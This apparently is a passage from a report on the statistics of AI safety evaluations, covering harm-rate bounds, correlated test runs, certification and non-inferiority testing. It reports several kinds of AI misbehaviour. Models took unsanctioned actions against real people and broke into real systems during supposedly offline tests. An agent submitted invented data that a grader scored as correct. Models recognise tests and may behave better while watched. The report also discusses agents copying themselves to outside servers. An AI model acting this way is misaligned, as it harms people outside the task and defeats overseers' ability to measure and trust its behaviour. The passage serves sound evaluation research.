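The formula also bounds only the harm that the grader detects. If the grader misses half of all harms, a harm rate of 2% is still possible after 299 attempts with no detected harm. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that could not detect invented data. On the paper's benchmark, in which agents collect and clean trade records, the original grader gave an invented dataset the same score as the correct one, 0.987, because it checked the format and the agent's own account of its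 work but not the data.

### Thirty repeats of ten scenarios

Running ten scenarios 30 times each produces 300 attempts, but usually much less evidence than 300 independent tests. Suppose an agent always causes harm in 10% of situations and never in the others. Ten randomly chosen scenarios will include none of the harmful situations with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and repeating each scenario 30 times doesn't change that. The 300 attempts then provide only as much evidence as ten independent tests, so even if the agent never causes harm in them, the evaluator can't rule out a 26% rate of harm at 95% confidence.

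Most agents fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. The usual shortcut divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the intraclass correlation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that the shortcut is only approximate here and recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each scenario its own harm rate. Applied to 300 clean attempts, the two methods give these upper bounds:

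| Correlation within scenarios | Shortcut | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |

If no run fails, the evaluator can't tell from the results which row applies, because results that are all zero don't vary. The evaluator has to take the correlation from other data or assume it is high.

*BLINDSPOT*, a safety benchmark by Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), has more than 2,500 recorded interactions from only 35 scenarios. In these interactions, a simulated user often tries to talk an agent into a forbidden action. The interactions vary because there are 22 families of attack and the simulated user adapts to the agent's replies, but a claim about new kinds of workplace still rests on 35 scenarios. The main results list unsafe-action rates of 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 without uncertainty intervals,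 so a reader can't tell whether either rate is reliably below 5%.

### Averages that hide harm

Suppose 5 of an agent's 25 runs score 0 and the other 20 score 1. The mean is 0.8. The interquartile mean is 1.0, because trimming the lowest quarter of the scores removes every failure.

A *tail average*, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst scores. In the example, the worst fifth of scores averages 0, and the worst quarter averages 0.2 because it includes the five zeros and a few ones. The simplest tail measure is the score of the single worst run.

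Zhang and colleagues fixed their grader and let the models make the decisions that the scaffold used to make. GPT-4o then ranked fifth of eight models by mean score, but its worst score was 0.00, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. Someone who must clean up after each failure might reasonably prefer the smaller model, regardless of mean scores.

With few runs, however, the worst observed score is usually better than the agent's true worst outcomes. Five runs have only a 23% chance of including one from the worst 5% of outcomes, and ten runs have a 40% chance. Raising that chance to 95% requires 59 runs, and the same calculation gives the 59 clean attempts needed to bound a rate at 5%.

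Tail averages have the same problem. With ten runs, the average of the worst tenth is the lowest score. For normally distributed scores, this lowest score is typically 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, while the true average of the worst tenth is 1.75 below. As with ranges, two agents' worst runs are comparable only if both had the same number of runs.

### Certifying a policy against a failure limit

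*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies an exact upper bound to trained policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. It counts an episode as a failure if the policy does not complete the task or exceeds a budget for safety violations. Either measure alone can mislead. For example, one policy for a simulated walking robot failed at its task in 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

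One study tested four policies in each of three simulated environments, with 10,000 episodes per setting, and certified a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. Without added noise, two of the twelve passed. Another, which drove a simulated car, failed in 4.60% of episodes but was rejected because its upper bound was 5.10%.

That rejection depended on a correction for multiple settings. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence in all nine combinations of sensor and action noise at once, which requires about 98.9% confidence in each. A 90% bound for the noise-free setting alone would have been about 4.9%, low enough for the car policy to pass. The correction is appropriate for a claim about the whole range of noise, but a buyer who cares only about noise-free operation would not need it.

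A certificate also applies only to the conditions tested. One of the two certified policies failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise but in 68% when the stronger noise affected both its sensors and its actions.

The bound assumes that episodes are independent. GS and colleagues met this assumption by drawing a new starting state and new noise for each episode, but a real radio network or factory doesn't reset between jobs, so its episodes may not be independent. GS and colleagues also trained each policy from a single seed, so a buyer who retrained a policy with the same algorithm would need a new certificate.

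Their guarantee for average reward is much weaker than the one for failures. It uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, which needs only the lowest and highest possible rewards, a and b:

lower bound = observed mean − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ)/2N)

Here N is the number of episodes and δ is the permitted chance of error. After 10,000 episodes, one policy had an average reward of 26.5, but the lower bound on its expected reward was −273.5. The bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because it allows for rewards anywhere in a range about 20,000 wide. For pass-or-fail results the range is 1, so the same formula would subtract only 1.5 percentage points from the observed pass rate.

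### How much evidence a clean benchmark provides

Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible harm rates, p and half of p. The clean record favors the lower rate by a factor of:

[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]ⁿ

For AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, this factor is about 14 if p is 1%, which is substantial evidence, but only 1.3 if p is 0.1%. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts if p is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. At rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not double the odds, so Kaur concludes that claims about such rare harms need evidence other than benchmarks.

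Kaur also argues that a clean sheet can be stronger evidence than one observed harm, by a factor of 1.4 when p is 1%. But at that rate both results favor the lower harm rate, because a rate of 1% predicts about five harms in 520 prompts. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean sheet as the stronger evidence, only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Even then, the "safer" hypothesis only halves the harm rate, and the halved rate may still be too high.

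These calculations assume independent prompts, a fixed grading rule and harm rates that Kaur chose for illustration. They also assume the test resembles real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

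### Extrapolating to rarer behaviors

Counting harms discards information when some prompts come closer to producing harm than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate the probability that each prompt produces a given harmful output, even if it never does so in the test. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts:

1. Estimate the harm probability p for each of, say, 1,000 prompts.
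2. Convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
4. Extend the line to prompts that are one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If p is the probability of harm, −ln p has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a 3% chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in 100,000 an 18% chance. A small test could therefore reveal a serious problem at scale even if it produced no harmful outputs.

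Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts in which 72% were within a factor of ten, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore better suited to finding problems early than to certifying that none exist.

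It also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and its line depends on only ten prompts. Most of the experiments use the model's token probabilities to compute the probability of one specific harmful text. This takes much less compute than sampling many answers, but it requires access to those probabilities and may miss other harmful answers. The models tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

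### Dangerous abilities and repeated tries

An attacker who wants an agent to break into a computer system can usually try again after a failure, so the relevant measure is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (*pass@k*), not the average success rate. An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

The same algebra gives the amount of testing required. Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 5% chance of success. The success rate p must satisfy (1 − p)ᵏ ≥ 0.95, and n clean attempts rule out every p for which (1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05. Therefore:

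n/k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The evaluator needs about 58 clean attempts for every attempt the attacker may make, or 5,841 if the attacker may make 100.

In long tasks, such as an agent setting up its own server and copying itself there, success may be too rare to observe even once. Phuong and colleagues (2024) therefore divided such tasks into milestones and started the agent from a prepared state before each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that what a record with no successes proves then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

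One reanalysis covered a task with four milestones, where the agent had failed all ten tries at each milestone. It estimated how many tries at a milestone the agent could make in the real world before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 (or 185 by a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it passes.

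The worst case compatible with the 40 failures is a success rate of roughly 8.8% per try at every milestone. If each failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or 0.006%, from any given starting point. In 169 tries there are 166 possible starting points, and 166 × 0.006% is just under 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and 11 tries give it more than a 1% chance.

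Evaluators need more clean tries if an agent keeps its progress after a failure, and the difference grows with the number of tries the agent makes. To show that an agent making a million tries has at most a 0.01% chance of completing a four-milestone task, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean tries if each failure erases all progress and 16 million if progress is kept.

These bounds assume that, after any sequence of events, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared state. The test can't check this assumption. It fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, finds another route or skips a milestone. It also fails if tries share a hidden cause. Suppose 8% of attackers know a prompt that makes the agent succeed at everything, and all other attackers always fail. A try at either of two milestones then succeeds 8% of the time. Multiplying the two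 rates gives a 0.64% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 8%.

An agent's failures are also weak evidence of safety if the evaluator did not elicit its full ability. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means running the same test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a team of testers gets a dangerous result from 90% of capable models and, falsely, from 10% of safe ones. If the team gets no such result from a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If the false alarm rate were 85%, the odds would rise by only 50%. These rates apply to the whole testing campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has done one test rather than 100.

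Low overall risk does not imply that a model's ability is below its threshold. METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks, reviewed Anthropic's claims about models that automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

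### Showing that a new version is no less safe

Finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that the new one is as safe as the old one. For that, the evaluator needs a *non-inferiority test*:

1. Choose a margin, the largest increase in harm that would be acceptable, before seeing any results.
2. Test both versions under the same conditions.
3. Calculate the one-sided 95% upper bound for the new version's harm rate minus the old one's.
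4. Accept the new version only if that bound is below the margin.

This is half of an equivalence test. It leaves out the end of the interval where the new version is much safer, because that result would not be a safety problem.

Suppose the old version causes harm in 10 of 1,000 attempts and the new one in 12 of 1,000. The difference is 0.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.47, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.67). The one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.47, or 0.97 points. The new version therefore fails if the largest acceptable increase is 0.5 points and barely passes if it is 1 point, which would allow the harm rate to double.

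If two versions of an agent both have a true harm rate of 1%, it takes about 4,900 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of showing that one version's rate is at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the other's. Pairing the versions on the same scenarios can reduce that number.

A few runs of a safety benchmark are rarely enough to show that a new version of an agent is not meaningfully more harmful than the old one. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs of each version put the upper confidence bound on the increase in harm 1.8 points above the observed increase. If the largest acceptable increase is 1 point, the new version could pass only if it scored at least 0.8 points better than the old one.

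Repeated comparisons with the previous version can also let safety decline slowly. Ten successive versions could each be 0.4 points worse than the last and pass with a margin of 0.5, even though the final one would be 4 points worse than the original. Also comparing every version with a fixed reference prevents this, provided the reference was safe enough.

### What laboratories report

Readers can calculate a bound only if a laboratory publishes the number of harms and the number of attempts. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading developers and found both numbers stated exactly for only one measure of harm. None of the documents reported how strongly repeated attempts were correlated.

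A result from the Claude 2 model card, which Kaur discusses in detail, shows why it also matters whether harmful answers are counted per prompt or per answer. The model gave a harmful answer on 4 of 328 prompts, which implies a per-prompt rate between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per answer, because they receive individual answers.

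The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 11% to 35%. At the observed rate of 21%, a set of five runs would have included no such action 31% of the time. The rate applies to a test in which the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off.

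A count can also mislead if the denominator is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a simple filter had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

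To measure how often the models misbehave when they can, the relevant denominator is the number of runs in which a model had access to an outside system by mistake. Four in 481 million is not that rate, because the wider search included training logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, where a model may have had no opportunity to reach an outside system. The wider search is more useful as evidence that few similar incidents went unnoticed, though this depends on how reliably the filter and Claude recognize them.

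Some safety claims are not based on a count of test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims about misalignment in words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and draws on combined evidence from tests, training methods and experience with earlier models. These judgments may be reasonable, but no single test has enough runs to confirm them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that companies and outside investigators should publish much more of the underlying evidence.

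### What more runs cannot settle

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's misalignment claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

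Doubt about whether a test can detect a dangerous model is more serious than a wide confidence interval. If a dangerous model would pass the test almost as often as a safe one, passing is weak evidence of safety, and repeating the test a thousand times may leave the same danger undetected.

One cause is that models increasingly recognize tests. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, mainly over how sensitive its alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little indication of whether the awareness made the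 model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 43% of them. Only about 170 of 299 clean attempts would then be informative, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 1.8%. This is optimistic because it assumes the unrecognized tests are otherwise typical. If the model recognizes every test in which serious harm is possible, the clean record places no limit on harm in real use.

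Test awareness can also undermine comparisons between versions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. The newer models would pass a non-inferiority test either way. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to change how realistic the test seems, or suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and see whether its behavior changes.

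More runs don't correct for unrepresentative tests or weak elicitation. Even a million clean attempts at simple requests don't bound the harm a skilled attacker could cause. Repeated failures with a poor scaffold also don't show what an agent could achieve with a better one. Højmark and colleagues (2024), cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, found that estimates from separate milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task. Evaluators can look for such gaps by changing the test, using positive controls, more realistic scenarios and several independent teams of testers.
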